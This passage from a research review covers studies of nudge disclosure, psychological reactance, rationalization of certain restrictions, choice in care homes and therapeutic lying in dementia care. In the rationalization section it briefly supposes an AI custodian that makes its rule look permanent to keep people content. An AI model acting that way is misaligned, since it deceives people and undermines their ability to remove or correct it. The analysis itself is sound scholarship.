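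The researchers offer two replies. The first is that if people are the proper judges of their own autonomy, they cannot be biased about it. This removes the problem by definition, and it would count Olson's spectators as fully autonomous. The second, better reply is that people who had read and understood that a default was likely to sway them still rated themselves as highly autonomous. It would be odd to dismiss their judgement while accepting what people say about their freedom in the rest of life, where nobody explains the influences on them. But someone can understand that defaults sway people in general without knowing whether this one swayed her, and she may believe the message but assume that it applies only to other people.

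The autonomy scale can detect some differences, since donors and non-donors got different scores. But the experiments didn't include a group whose autonomy had certainly fallen, such as people whom the researchers forced to donate. Researchers have tested the threat scale this way, and people reported more threat from a mandate than from a default. Without a similar test of the autonomy scale, finding no difference in autonomy scores could mean either that a default doesn't reduce autonomy or that the scale can't detect the reduction.

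All three explanations are probably partly right. When the choice is small, the way out is easy and the aim is popular, it is reasonable to conclude that people lose little or nothing they care about. The autonomy bias matters more when influence is hidden or hard to escape, because people might then give the same high ratings whatever was happening to them.

### Fairness, and learning about it afterwards

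People can feel free and still think that someone has treated them unfairly. In other experiments in Michaelsen's thesis, people who had faced a default judged it to be fair, but less fair than having no default. Disclosing the default could make these judgements better or worse, depending on how people came to evaluate it, and people facing a disclosed default could find it less fair than an undisclosed one. Someone comparing two companies might give credit to the one that admits to setting a default, but a customer who deals with only one company mainly learns from the disclosure that it is trying to steer her.

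People also thought worse of whoever had set up the choice if they learned about the nudge only after choosing, but not simply because there was a default. Michaelsen found the same pattern in the wider literature, where telling people in advance generally left the choice architect's reputation unharmed and telling them afterwards could damage it. A customer who learns about the default from her first bill may wonder why nobody told her while she could still untick the box.

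### Whether people count a nudged choice as their own

A person who learns about a nudge might also decide that the choice wasn't really hers. Haltman, Reczek and Lamberton summarize eight studies of this in *The Impact of Nudge Awareness on Self-Perceptions*. Participants made a choice involving a nudge, or read that they had made one. The researchers told half of them about the nudge, then asked everyone how they saw themselves in that area of life, for instance how health-conscious or charitable they were.

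People who learned about the nudge shifted their view of themselves away from the choice it encouraged. Compared with people who didn't know about it, they considered themselves less charitable when it had encouraged donations and less health-conscious when it had encouraged healthier meals. They considered themselves more health-conscious when it had encouraged fattening food, and more financially responsible when it had encouraged paying only the minimum on a credit card. Haltman and colleagues conclude that people blame or credit the nudge for what they did, and so treat the choice as weaker evidence of who they are. In one study, how much people agreed that an influence had led to their choice partly explained the shift.

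Making excuses can't explain why people also gave up credit for donating and eating well, but those studies asked people to imagine making a choice that the researchers had assigned to them. The two studies described as involving actual choices both used menus that grouped the options to encourage unhealthy ones, so people in those studies had a reason to make excuses.

The effect also looks smaller when people really choose. Learning about the nudge raised ratings of health-consciousness by 1.31 points in a study that assigned people a choice, by 0.39 points in one where they made their own, and by 0.35 points in one where they also received the fruit or candy bar they had picked. The studies used different menus, so the comparison is rough, but the difference resembles the gap between expected and experienced autonomy. In the first study where people made their own choice, the effect appeared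 only among those who scored fairly high on a scale of how much they resent being influenced.

These results are preliminary. Haltman's (2024) CV, dated June, listed the full paper as still in preparation under a new title, *Awareness of Having Been Nudged Triggers Oppositional Shifts in Self-Perceptions*. Until then, the work had appeared in posters and conference talks.

If the effect holds up, it complicates the finding that disclosure leaves felt autonomy intact, because people who attribute a choice to the menu evidently see themselves less as its origin. The findings may conflict because of what the researchers told people and when. Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström warned people before they chose that a format might influence them, so they could resist it and take responsibility for what they did. Haltman and colleagues told people about the nudge after they had chosen. An employee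 who reads beforehand that her company's pension form favours one fund can still choose that fund as her own decision. If she learns this ten years later, she may no longer know whether the decision was ever hers.

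## Experiments on reactance when people find that their freedom is limited

An employee who learns that her pension form favoured one fund may wonder whose decision it was. She may also get angry and move her money, even if the fund has done well, which would be a case of reactance. Most research on reactance starts from the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory.

### How reactance is supposed to work

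Suppose a tenant has always painted her flat however she liked, and a new landlord tells her to choose from six colours. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, a review of the theory, divide the process into four steps:

1. She believes that she has a particular freedom, such as painting the bedroom black.
2. She sees that the landlord is threatening this freedom or has taken it away.
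3. She experiences reactance, getting angry and thinking of arguments against the rule.
4. She tries to restore the freedom.

The last step can take several forms. She might paint the bedroom black anyway, which researchers call a *boomerang effect*. If she can't, she might encourage a neighbour to do it, or criticise the landlord. Black may also appeal to her more than before. In an early experiment by Brehm and his colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift.

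In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the order of the steps in the reactance process with 955 people online. A sequence in which people first perceive a threat and then experience reactance fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

Reactance should be stronger when the freedom is important, the threat is severe, or nothing else can meet the same need. A tenant who wants a dark bedroom should mind the rule more if she can't hang curtains either. *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, an early article on reactance, adds that a threat should arouse more reactance if it implies further threats. The tenant may care little about black paint but worry that the landlord will ban pets next. The evidence for some of these predictions is limited. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which reactance grew with the proportion of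 people's freedoms that were threatened, and another that did not find this.

Rosenberg and Siegel (2021) found that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted no worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one. If this holds more widely, making people feel secure could make them less willing to accept control.

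The theory makes a different prediction for someone who never expected the freedom. *New Directions in Reactance Research* explains that people believe they have specific freedoms, not that they are free in every situation. They must know about a freedom and feel able to exercise it before anyone can threaten it. A tenant who grew up in flats with six permitted colours, and knows of no other arrangement, has nothing to restore, though she might object if the landlord cut the number to four. A lack of reactance can therefore mean either that people have kept every freedom they care about or that they never knew about the freedoms they lack. The experiments below can't test this, because they all concern things people were used to doing or deciding for themselves.

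### Explaining a snack nudge

*On nudging and psychological reactance* (Just and Gabrielyan, 2025) examined what happens when people learn the purpose of a nudge. Its experiment was based on one from 2012, in which researchers cut potato chip consumption by more than half by colouring some of the chips in a can red to help people notice how many they were eating. The work of one of those researchers, Brian Wansink, has since come under suspicion.

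In the new experiment, each person had a can of 35 chips while watching about 20 minutes of a television comedy. Just and Gabrielyan report the results in an earlier working paper.

| Chips | People | Average number eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39 | 9.3 |
| Every fifth chip red, purpose not explained | 65 | 8.1 |
| Every fifth chip red, purpose explained | 37 | 15.6 |
| Purpose explained, then a choice of can | 71 | 13.6 |

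Without an explanation, the red chips reduced consumption by 13%, which could easily be chance. (The working paper's text gives 34%, which doesn't match the paper's own averages.) But people who had heard that the colouring led people to eat less ate almost twice as many chips as those who knew only that every fifth chip was red, and 68% more than people with plain chips. Both differences were statistically significant.

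This looks like a boomerang effect, but the results from people who chose their own can make that explanation less convincing. Those who chose the red chips ate 13.6 on average, although nobody had imposed the nudge on them. People who asked for plain chips and got them had no nudge to resist, yet they ate 12.3. Perhaps the talk about eating less annoyed people, whichever can they got. Just and Gabrielyan also suggest that people may have overcompensated for the nudge while trying to eat their usual amount, which would look the same as reactance in a count of chips.

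The experiment's 212 participants also provide less evidence than 212 people snacking alone would have, because Just and Gabrielyan assigned whole sessions to each condition, and people in the same room can copy each other's eating.

In the abstract of their working paper, Just and Gabrielyan wrote that they had replicated the original nudge, but in the published abstract they say only that they attempted to, which fits the data better. They also report in the published abstract that a majority of participants preferred a nudged product, though the nudge failed when people knew about it. According to the working paper, 66% said they would buy the nudged chips if both kinds cost the same, but only 15% would pay more to eat at a restaurant that nudged them. So people can welcome help with eating less and still eat more after hearing how the help works, which a survey of their opinions about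 nudges would not show.

### Refusing what one would otherwise have chosen

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran online experiments in three countries about hypothetical government interventions. Most participants accepted the interventions, but a substantial proportion would have preferred the government just to provide information. Some said they would reject the option the government was promoting, even though they would have chosen it without the intervention.

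*Arad and Rubinstein (2015) on the People's Perspective on Nudges* (2018), a blog outline of an early draft, reports responses from students in Israel, Germany and the United States. In one scenario, the government required a savings plan that set aside 8% of employees' pay unless they opted out. Depending on the country, between 28% and 53% of students viewed the plan negatively, including some who intended to save 8% anyway.

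People seemed to object because they were concerned about manipulation and feared that the government would move on to measures they could not refuse. An implied further threat of this kind should strengthen reactance. People objected less when the intervention came from an employer.

Hedlin and Sunstein (2016), in *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use?*, asked 1,245 people about hypothetical green energy programmes. Asking people to choose between green and standard energy did more to promote green energy than enrolling them in it automatically. The researchers attribute this to guilt and reactance. People approved of the green default less than of a standard default, but only when green energy cost extra. This could be reactance, or people may have disliked a default that would raise their bills.

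In both studies, the researchers inferred reactance from people's answers about imaginary policies. It is unclear whether those people felt less free. Someone who opts out in defiance is using the freedom in question and may feel highly autonomous.

A Dutch law provides an example from outside the laboratory. In 2016, one chamber of parliament passed a bill to make people organ donors unless they opted out. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* (2018) quotes a report that the number of people registering as non-donors rose that month to about 40 times its earlier level. The increase was temporary. Some new refusals were probably practical, since people who did not want to donate would soon have to say so. But other people withdrew after having already registered as donors. The bill would not have changed their status, so reactance better explains their withdrawal, although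 the publicity may also have led some to reconsider.

*The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging* (Bruns and Perino, 2023) compared a recommendation, a default and a mandate in an experiment on climate protection. Participants saw the mandate as the greatest threat to their freedom, followed by the default and then the recommendation.

In *Point at, Nudge, or Push Private Provisions to a Public Good* (Bruns and Perino, 2018), people contributed to climate protection after receiving a recommendation, a default or a compulsory minimum. Some also learned who was behind the intervention, such as experts or politicians, but this made little difference. *Environmental Policy* (Bruns, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports that defaults could reduce the contributions of people who were already highly motivated, compared with the other two interventions. Reactance could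 explain the reduction, but a default may also suggest to generous people that a smaller gift is enough.

Nudges can also irritate people who haven't been told what the nudges are for. In *The role of green nudges in triggering psychological reactance*, Carrel (2026) had 150 students choose between a vegetarian dish and one with meat. Four kinds of nudge all raised reactance, and none directly increased vegetarian choices. Students with more reactance were less likely to choose the vegetarian dish. But Carrel did not randomly assign reactance, so the link may exist because students who already wanted meat found the nudges more annoying.

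### Inferring a motive

Friestad and Wright's 1994 *persuasion knowledge model* describes how people respond when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. In this model, people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself, including which tactics work and which are fair. In a 1986 speech, Wright called people's theories of marketers' tactics a "schemer schema". A customer may leave a pre-ticked box ticked for a charity she trusts, but untick it for a company she thinks is after her money.

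The model helps explain how a nudge that removes no options can still provoke reactance if people think someone is trying to influence them. But people's opinions of a nudge depend on more than what they know about the tactic. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these opinions depended heavily on people's politics, and that this bias disappeared when the researchers removed the partisan cues.

People also often misjudge how well tactics work. Many think educational campaigns work better than defaults. This may be one reason disclosed defaults provoke so little resistance, since people who underestimate a tactic have little reason to guard against it.

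In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied how people respond to visible control when real money is at stake. One player had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and a second player received two points for each one given. The second player could first require a minimum gift or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, the first players gave an average of 17.5 points if the second player imposed it and 23 if they were left free, even though the minimum ruled out the smallest gifts. Most of those who gave less under control said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy. However, when Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment with 476 people in 2012, the effect was mostly too small to make control unprofitable.

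Control can also put people off things they are willing to do voluntarily. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, asked 3,306 Germans whether they would agree to do various things for the climate if the government strongly recommended them, and if it enforced them. 63% agreed to keep their living room no warmer than 21°C if it was voluntary, and 25% if it was compulsory. The share who did not agree at all rose from 11% to 43%.

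For all five climate policies, the best predictor of this resistance was the belief that the enforced version "restricts my freedom". People usually resisted less if they thought the policy was effective, but this made no difference for room temperature or eating meat, which Schmelz and Bowles consider more invasive. These are correlations, so people may have called a policy ineffective because they already disliked it. Each person also rated both versions, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast.

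### When the restriction is certain

Reactance theory suggests that people will fight for lost freedoms, but other research suggests that they come to see the good side of situations they cannot change. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people fight a restriction when there is still a chance of avoiding it, and come to see its good side when it is certain.

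In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. In one condition, they read nothing more. In the other two, they also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. One of these groups read that the law would definitely come into effect, and the other that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

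The table shows how far each group's attitude differed from that of students who had not read about any law. The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, and positive ones mean a more favourable view of lower limits.

| | Law certain | Law likely but not certain |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Students who drove often | 0.41 | −0.40 |

Students who rarely drove showed no clear effect in either direction. The negative effect among all students was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but both effects were significant among frequent drivers.

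The second experiment tested an alternative explanation, that students might have assumed an unopposed law must be good and a contested one must be flawed. Laurin and colleagues had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were only judging the quality of the law, the country should not have mattered. But certainty affected attitudes only when the ban was American. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who read that the ban was certain placed less value on using a phone while driving, and those who read that it might not pass placed more value on it, even if the chance of it failing was small.

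The theory is interesting, but these two experiments are not conclusive. The groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and several results were close to the threshold for significance. The participants also only read about the laws, and rated them immediately.

Later studies by the same researchers extend the idea but don't exactly repeat the experiments. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had few mental resources to spare. In three field studies published in 2018, Laurin found that people rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency more in the days just after each began than just before. These studies are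 more realistic, but a large independent replication of the original design would better test the effect of certainty.

The German surveys give a reason to doubt that people readily get used to control. Resistance to enforced Covid measures stayed about the same across four waves over two years, although the policies kept changing. This does not directly contradict Laurin and colleagues, because the respondents were considering what the government might enforce, and Covid measures were temporary, so people had reason to think they could escape them.

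In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction is pointless if nothing can change it, but if people have a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more gives them a reason to try. In their article, she and her colleagues apply this to the uprisings in the Middle East at the time. Citizens may accept a regime that seems permanent, then turn against it when they see similar regimes fall.

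An AI custodian that nobody could ever remove would be an extreme case of a restriction that is certain to apply. If the effect carried over, people might come to approve of the custodian because they were stuck with it. Their approval would then be poor evidence that it treated them well, since they might have rationalised worse treatment too. Giving them a small but real chance of ending the arrangement would increase their actual autonomy but might make them less content. If the custodian's goal were to keep people content, it would therefore have a reason to make its rule look permanent, whether or not it was.

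But losing all power is very different from having to drive more slowly. Laurin and colleagues think some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise, even when they are certain to take effect, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. People who can't restore a freedom may also become helpless without approving of the loss. In Brehm's later work with Camille Wortman, people who fail to regain control eventually stop trying. Someone watching only for protest would have trouble telling this helplessness from contentment.

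### Giving reactance somewhere else to go

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, argue that reactance is goal-directed, and that the goal is often autonomy in general more than the particular thing forbidden. If so, people should react less when they have another way to get what they want. For example, a tenant might mind a rule about paint less if her landlord let her choose the carpets. In a 2015 experiment by Shen, a threatening message about skin cancer aroused less reactance when it offered two ways of complying, sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it offered one.

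Schumpe and her colleagues also tested *reactance decoys*, unrelated objects that they gave people to judge before showing them an advertisement. People who had expressed an opinion on the decoy reported less reactance to the advertisement and liked the product more. Warning people that someone was about to try to persuade them made them react more strongly to the decoy, which in turn made them more willing to buy the product.

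Letting people express an opinion first gives whoever manages their choices a way to reduce resistance without giving up any control that matters. For example, a company could let staff debate the office furniture just before announcing new working hours. However, the experiments concerned advertisements, and the researchers assumed, but did not measure, that expressing an opinion had satisfied people's need for autonomy. A tactic that works once on shoppers might also fail on employees who have experienced it for years.

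### Why disclosed defaults usually don't provoke this

The meta-analysis of disclosed nudges found no clear increase in reactions such as perceived threat, which seems to conflict with the findings of angry organ donors and people eating twice as many chips. A later theory of Brehm's, described by Schumpe and Leander, could reconcile these findings. It holds that people try harder to restore a freedom as restoring it becomes more difficult, but give up once it seems impossible. Reactance should therefore be weakest when the freedom is very easy to restore, as when people can untick a box, or impossible to restore, as when a law is certain to pass. It should be stronger against a bill that might still fail.

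How easy it is to opt out may matter a great deal, but the evidence is indirect. Bruns and Perino compared a default with a mandate, and Schmelz and Bowles compared voluntary with enforced policies. Both studies show that people care whether they can refuse at all. Neither tested whether reactance differs when refusing takes one click, ten minutes or several months. A phone contract that renews by default and takes months to cancel would be a better test of reactance than a box that people can untick.

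Researchers have tested the timing of disclosure more directly, but mostly for outcomes other than anger, such as how ethical the landlord's default seemed to people in the apartment experiment. People may feel more deceived when they find out later, as when the public reacted angrily to secret experiments on digital platforms. But early disclosure doesn't always prevent reactance, because Just and Gabrielyan found it even though they explained the red chips before anyone had eaten one.

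The results are mixed on whether the motive people infer matters. In experiments by Paunov and colleagues, a default worked better when people thought the researchers were disclosing it voluntarily, and Arad and Rubinstein found less opposition to interventions by employers than by governments. But in the climate experiment, learning who was behind an intervention hardly affected donations. People may infer a motive from the request itself, whoever makes it.

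*Agreement with the goal* probably prevents a lot of reactance, but some evidence suggests otherwise. *Immediate backfire?* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Mourato, 2023) describes an experiment in which 611 people in Britain considered a pledge to eat sustainably. Some who took the pledge could then choose a nudge to help them keep it, while others had a green default proposed to them. The default backfired among people who already intended to eat sustainably soon, although the effect faded when the analysis accounted for longer-term intentions. People can agree with a goal and still resent being steered towards it, particularly if they had already decided to pursue it themselves. The students who intended to save 8% and still disliked the savings plan may have felt something similar.

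## Studies of small choices and benevolent deception in care homes

Care-home residents usually can't leave as easily as the participants in these experiments, who could go home after eating chips or rating a policy. Well-meaning staff also arrange many of the residents' choices every day.

Soon after her lottery experiments, Langer studied care home residents with the psychologist Judith Rodin in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that their condition might be reversible.

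Researchers chose two floors of a Connecticut nursing home whose residents were similar, and randomly assigned a treatment to each floor. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide things such as how to arrange their rooms. They could each pick a plant to look after, and choose which of two nights to see a film, if they went at all. At a separate meeting, the administrator told second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. These residents were also given plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff told the residents which night they would see the film.

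Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being than those on the second. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, according to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness. The gap was much larger in the nurses' ratings, which showed overall improvement in 93% of fourth-floor residents and 21% of second-floor residents. Ten residents from the fourth floor and only one from the second entered a competition at the home to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

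The happiness figures cover 45 of the 91 residents, and the people who could answer a questionnaire were probably in better shape than the rest. The nurses did not know what Langer and Rodin were testing, but each floor's nurses rated their own residents and could see who was watering the plants.

### The choices and the speech

The floors differed in several ways, although people often retell this as a study of houseplants. Residents on one floor had a plant to care for, chose their film night and heard a speech about responsibility. Those on the other floor had no plant to care for and no choice of film night, and they heard a different speech. Any of these differences could have produced the result. The speech is a strong candidate because it may have changed how residents saw everything else in the home.

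The two speeches also mentioned some of the same opportunities. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they could decide where to visit their friends, and told second-floor residents that they were permitted to visit people on other floors. Both groups could visit friends, so the speeches differed here more in how they presented this option than in the option itself.

The study had no comparison floor where residents heard neither speech. The second-floor speech may have made residents more passive, so part of the gap between the floors may reflect harm to them rather than benefit to the other group. Happiness fell slightly on the second floor, which fits this explanation but could also be due to chance.

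Attention from the administrator is a less likely explanation, since both floors got a meeting and a follow-up visit, but attention from the nurses is harder to rule out. A resident who has just been told to voice her complaints will probably talk to the nurses more, and they may respond by spending more time with her.

It is also unclear whether the residents felt more in control. Langer and Rodin asked them and found no clear difference between the floors, but many residents had not understood the question. So the study gives reasonable evidence that the intervention as a whole made people livelier, but very little evidence about their sense of autonomy.

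### The correction to the death rate

Rodin and Langer followed up 18 months later and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the surviving fourth-floor residents as happier and more active. The study became famous because fewer fourth-floor residents had died, 7 of 47 (15%) compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. In the 18 months before the experiment, the death rate for the whole home had been 25%.

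The original article reported a miscalculated z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. The published correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, gives 1.73 and calls for "a more cautious interpretation of the mortality findings". Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, put the corrected p-value at about 0.08 and got a similarly inconclusive result from an ordinary chi-square test on the number of deaths. He doubted that the journal would have published the finding with the correct figure.

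Few people seem to have noticed the correction. McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes, reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* that the psychologist James Coyne had counted 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction.

Hall concludes that the choices had no true effect on mortality, which goes too far in the other direction. A rough 95% interval for the difference in death rates runs from 2 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to 31 points lower, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. If three of the other floor's deaths had happened on the fourth floor, the totals would have been equal.

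Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if Langer and Rodin had assigned each resident separately. They assigned two whole floors, to stop neighbours from comparing their treatment. Hall points out that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunlight or better nurses. Langer and Rodin had some protection against this, since they had picked floors with similar residents and the home put new arrivals wherever a room was free. But with only one floor per treatment, no statistical test can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the floor.

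### Visits that residents could schedule or predict

In 1976, Richard Schulz published an experiment designed to separate control over when a visitor comes from knowledge of when the visitor is coming, since anyone with control also has that knowledge. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups, and students made visits over about two months. One group decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last. Two other groups received visits matched to these, so that the three visited groups had about the same amount of company. In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported how the residents had fared two to three and a half years after the visits stopped.

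| Group | During the visits | After the visits ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resident decided when the student came | Better health and mood, more active | Steep decline |
| Resident knew in advance but didn't decide | Better health and mood, more active | Steep decline |
| Student came unannounced | No better than with no visits | Stable |
| No visits | – | Stable |

While the visits lasted, residents who could schedule them did no better than residents who only knew about them in advance. This suggests that the benefit came from having something to look forward to. But with ten people in each group, Schulz would have missed even a difference of 0.9 standard deviations about half the time, so control may also have had a substantial benefit of its own.

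In the follow-up, Schulz and Hanusa found no lasting benefit, and the two groups that had gained from the visits were the ones that declined. Losing company can't be the whole explanation, because residents who had received unannounced visits also lost their visitors and stayed much as they were. Losing control can't fully explain the decline either, because one of the two groups had never controlled the visits. Both groups had lost something good that they had been able to count on.

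This seems to conflict with the lasting improvement that Rodin and Langer reported. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the results differed because the residents could credit different things for feeling better. Langer and Rodin's administrator had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left, and they still had the same rooms to arrange. In Schulz's experiment, the improvement depended on a student who then left.

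If they are right, a choice that a custodian can withdraw is worth less than a secure one, and may leave people worse off than if they had never had it. Suppose a home lets residents choose their mealtimes for a three-month trial, then returns to serving everyone at noon. As reactance theory would predict, residents who had got used to choosing would probably mind this more than people who had always eaten at noon. The same concern applies to an AI custodian, which would be able to withdraw every choice it offered. But the evidence is one small experiment in one home, the follow-up relied on staff ratings, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Repeating it would also be hard to justify, because the researchers would have to expect that it might hurt people.

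### Later trials

Most later experiments on giving residents choices have been small and had favourable results. In 1983, George Banziger and Sharon Roush gave residents bird feeders to look after, along with a message about responsibility, and reported that they became happier and more active. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who heard a message about control and got real opportunities to exercise it with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group noticed the difference in their opportunities, whereas the 1976 study never established that its residents felt they had more control. But like the 1976 study, both experiments combined choices with an encouraging message, so they can't show which of the two mattered.

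A 2010 study by Craig Knight and colleagues was closer to the example of the tenant and her six paint colours. It followed 27 older people who were moving into a new care home, some of whom helped decide how to decorate the communal areas. Four months after the move, those who had helped reported greater well-being, used the communal areas more, and identified more strongly with the staff and the other residents. They made the decisions as a group, so the benefit may have come from getting to know each other in the process.

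In a 1999 observational study of a nursing home, Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan reported that residents who felt that the staff supported their autonomy tended to have better well-being. This may be because healthier and more cheerful residents get more say, or notice it more.

The agreement among these results is some evidence of a real effect, though publication bias may partly explain it. No large trial seems to have assigned many homes at random and tested choices separately from encouragement. Until one does, it is reasonable to believe that small real choices do residents some good, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much.

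### Imitation bus stops and dementia villages

None of these studies involved deceiving residents about whether their choices had any effect. Homes for people with dementia sometimes do this, usually because residents want to leave and would be in danger if they did.

By 2008, a care home in Düsseldorf had put up a copy of a local bus stop outside its entrance, where no bus ever stopped. Residents who wanted to go home would recognise the sign and sit down to wait. After a while, a member of staff would tell them that the bus was running late and invite them in for coffee. According to the home's director, within minutes they had forgotten that they wanted to leave. Before the home put up the stop, staff had sometimes had to ask the police to look for missing residents.

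The bus stop is a kind of dummy button, but unlike with most dummy buttons, a working version often couldn't provide what the person wants. For example, a woman of 85 who wants to go home may mean the house where she raised her children, which someone else has lived in for 30 years.

Dementia villages take a different approach, letting residents move around within a closed site. The best known, De Hogeweyk near Amsterdam, opened in 2009 for about 150 people with severe dementia. They live in small households on a site with streets, gardens, a supermarket, a café and a theatre. Residents can walk to the supermarket and bring back biscuits, but they can't walk out of the site, because the buildings form its boundary and staff watch the exit. Some journalists have compared the village to a film set. The people who run it object, with some justification, because residents can get real goods from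 the supermarket. Whether the village's limits are open or hidden depends on whether a given resident understands that she can't leave.

The evidence that either arrangement reduces distress is poor. For bus stops, it consists mainly of accounts by managers, who have good reason to remember the times it worked. Critics worry that some people become more upset when the bus doesn't come. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens. There has been no controlled trial of dementia villages that could isolate the effect of the setting. The villages also differ from ordinary homes in household size, outdoor space and how staff work. If their residents are calmer, the freedom to wander about may explain it better than any illusion.

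Researchers have tested disguised exits more directly. In 1989, Kevan Namazi and colleagues tried several ways of keeping nine residents from going out through an emergency door. Hiding the doorknob behind a piece of cloth, a form of covert steering, stopped them completely. But we can't tell from a count of exits whether the residents stopped wanting to leave or still wanted to but couldn't find the way. A Cochrane review in 2001 looked for randomised trials of such barriers and found none.

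### Untruths told to calm people

Most deception in dementia care happens in conversation. Suppose a resident keeps asking when her mother is coming, though her mother died decades ago. If a carer tells her that her mother is dead, she may grieve as though hearing the news for the first time, then ask again an hour later. The carer could instead say that her mother is at work, or avoid the question by asking what her mother was like.

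In a survey published in 2006 by the British psychologist Ian James and colleagues, 96% of care staff admitted to lying to people with dementia. *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013) reports a much smaller survey, in which 20 of 29 respondents said they had lied to someone who lacked the capacity to make decisions, judging the lie to be in that person's best interests. Nineteen had approved of carers doing so.

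James and colleagues also drew up guidelines for paid carers, which FutureLearn summarises in *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*. Carers should lie only in the person's best interests, for instance to ease distress, and someone should first assess whether the person has the mental capacity to handle the truth. Each home should agree on what counts as a lie, write down its policy on matters such as medication, and talk to the family. Other people therefore know about the deception and can object to it, even though the resident doesn't. This protects her from a careless or self-serving carer, but it doesn't help her direct her own life. In the 2013 survey, about three quarters of respondents thought the guidelines could improve communication, but only half thought they offered an ethical guide to practice.

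Staff generally report that these lies help. They may be right, but they are also the ones telling the lies, and their shifts are easier when a resident stops asking questions. An independent observer who didn't know what the carer had said could better judge whether the resident was less distressed. The closest thing to a proper test comes from trials of recordings of relatives' voices, which carers play to residents, sometimes as though the relative were on the phone. A 2017 Cochrane review found three randomised trials with 144 participants in total. Their results were mixed, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality.

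### What people with dementia say about being deceived

Day, James and colleagues (2011) asked people with dementia what they thought of being lied to. Participants considered a lie acceptable if it was in the best interests of the person being lied to. This depended on several things, including the carer's reason for telling the lie and whether the person would be aware of it.

Others were stricter. *Should I Lie* summarises focus groups with 14 people with dementia and 18 unpaid carers, whose opinions of lying ranged from "never acceptable" to acceptable in some circumstances. The people with dementia said that carers should start from a person's right to be treated as an equal human being. *Telling a good or white lie* (2020) describes similar conditions. The person telling the lie had to know the individual well and feel for them, and could legitimately lie only to relieve distress. Some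 unpaid carers thought professionals could lie too, if they also knew the person and took account of the family's wishes.

These answers support only some lies. A lie to stop a resident from crying over her mother would be acceptable, but a lie to get her to bed before the night shift starts would not, even if both worked equally well. People in the nudge surveys made a similar distinction when they approved of nudges that served the chooser's interests.

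These answers are hard to apply to the people whom carers lie to most, because those who can discuss the ethics of lying in an interview mostly have milder dementia. They were predicting how they would feel about being deceived, or judging deception as a policy, much like people who imagine a pre-ticked box. Asking a woman at the fake bus stop whether she minds would give the deception away, and she may not be able to say. Her earlier consent to being deceived would be some justification for deceiving her, and probably the best available, but it wouldn't show what the experience is like for her.

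### Noticing and forgetting

There is almost no systematic evidence on how often residents see through these arrangements. Day and colleagues found that whether a lie was acceptable depended partly on whether the person was aware of it, which suggests that people with dementia expect to catch some lies. A resident might recognise that a carer is humouring her and say nothing, as many of the people shown the wrong photograph did.

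Deception is also easier to sustain in dementia care than among healthy adults. The fake bus stop can work on the same person every week because she doesn't remember last week. A healthy adult would give up on the bus after a day or two, warn the neighbours and start to doubt what else the staff had told him. Even in the card tricks, people felt less free with repetition. So years of successful deception in dementia care would be very weak evidence that it could work on people with intact memories.

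Forgetting an event doesn't necessarily remove its effects. In 2014, Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. Those with Alzheimer's soon remembered little or nothing of the clips, but still felt sad or happy well after the clips ended. A resident who has waited for a bus that didn't come might likewise forget the bus and stay upset. If she stops asking to go home, staff could easily think the deception has comforted her.

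## Studies of platforms and AI systems that manage their users' choices

Many social media users have spent years with the same feeds without knowing that software picks what they see, even though, unlike the residents at the fake bus stop, they can remember the previous week and compare their experiences with friends. Some of the settings they adjust also do little or nothing.

### Feed settings that do nothing

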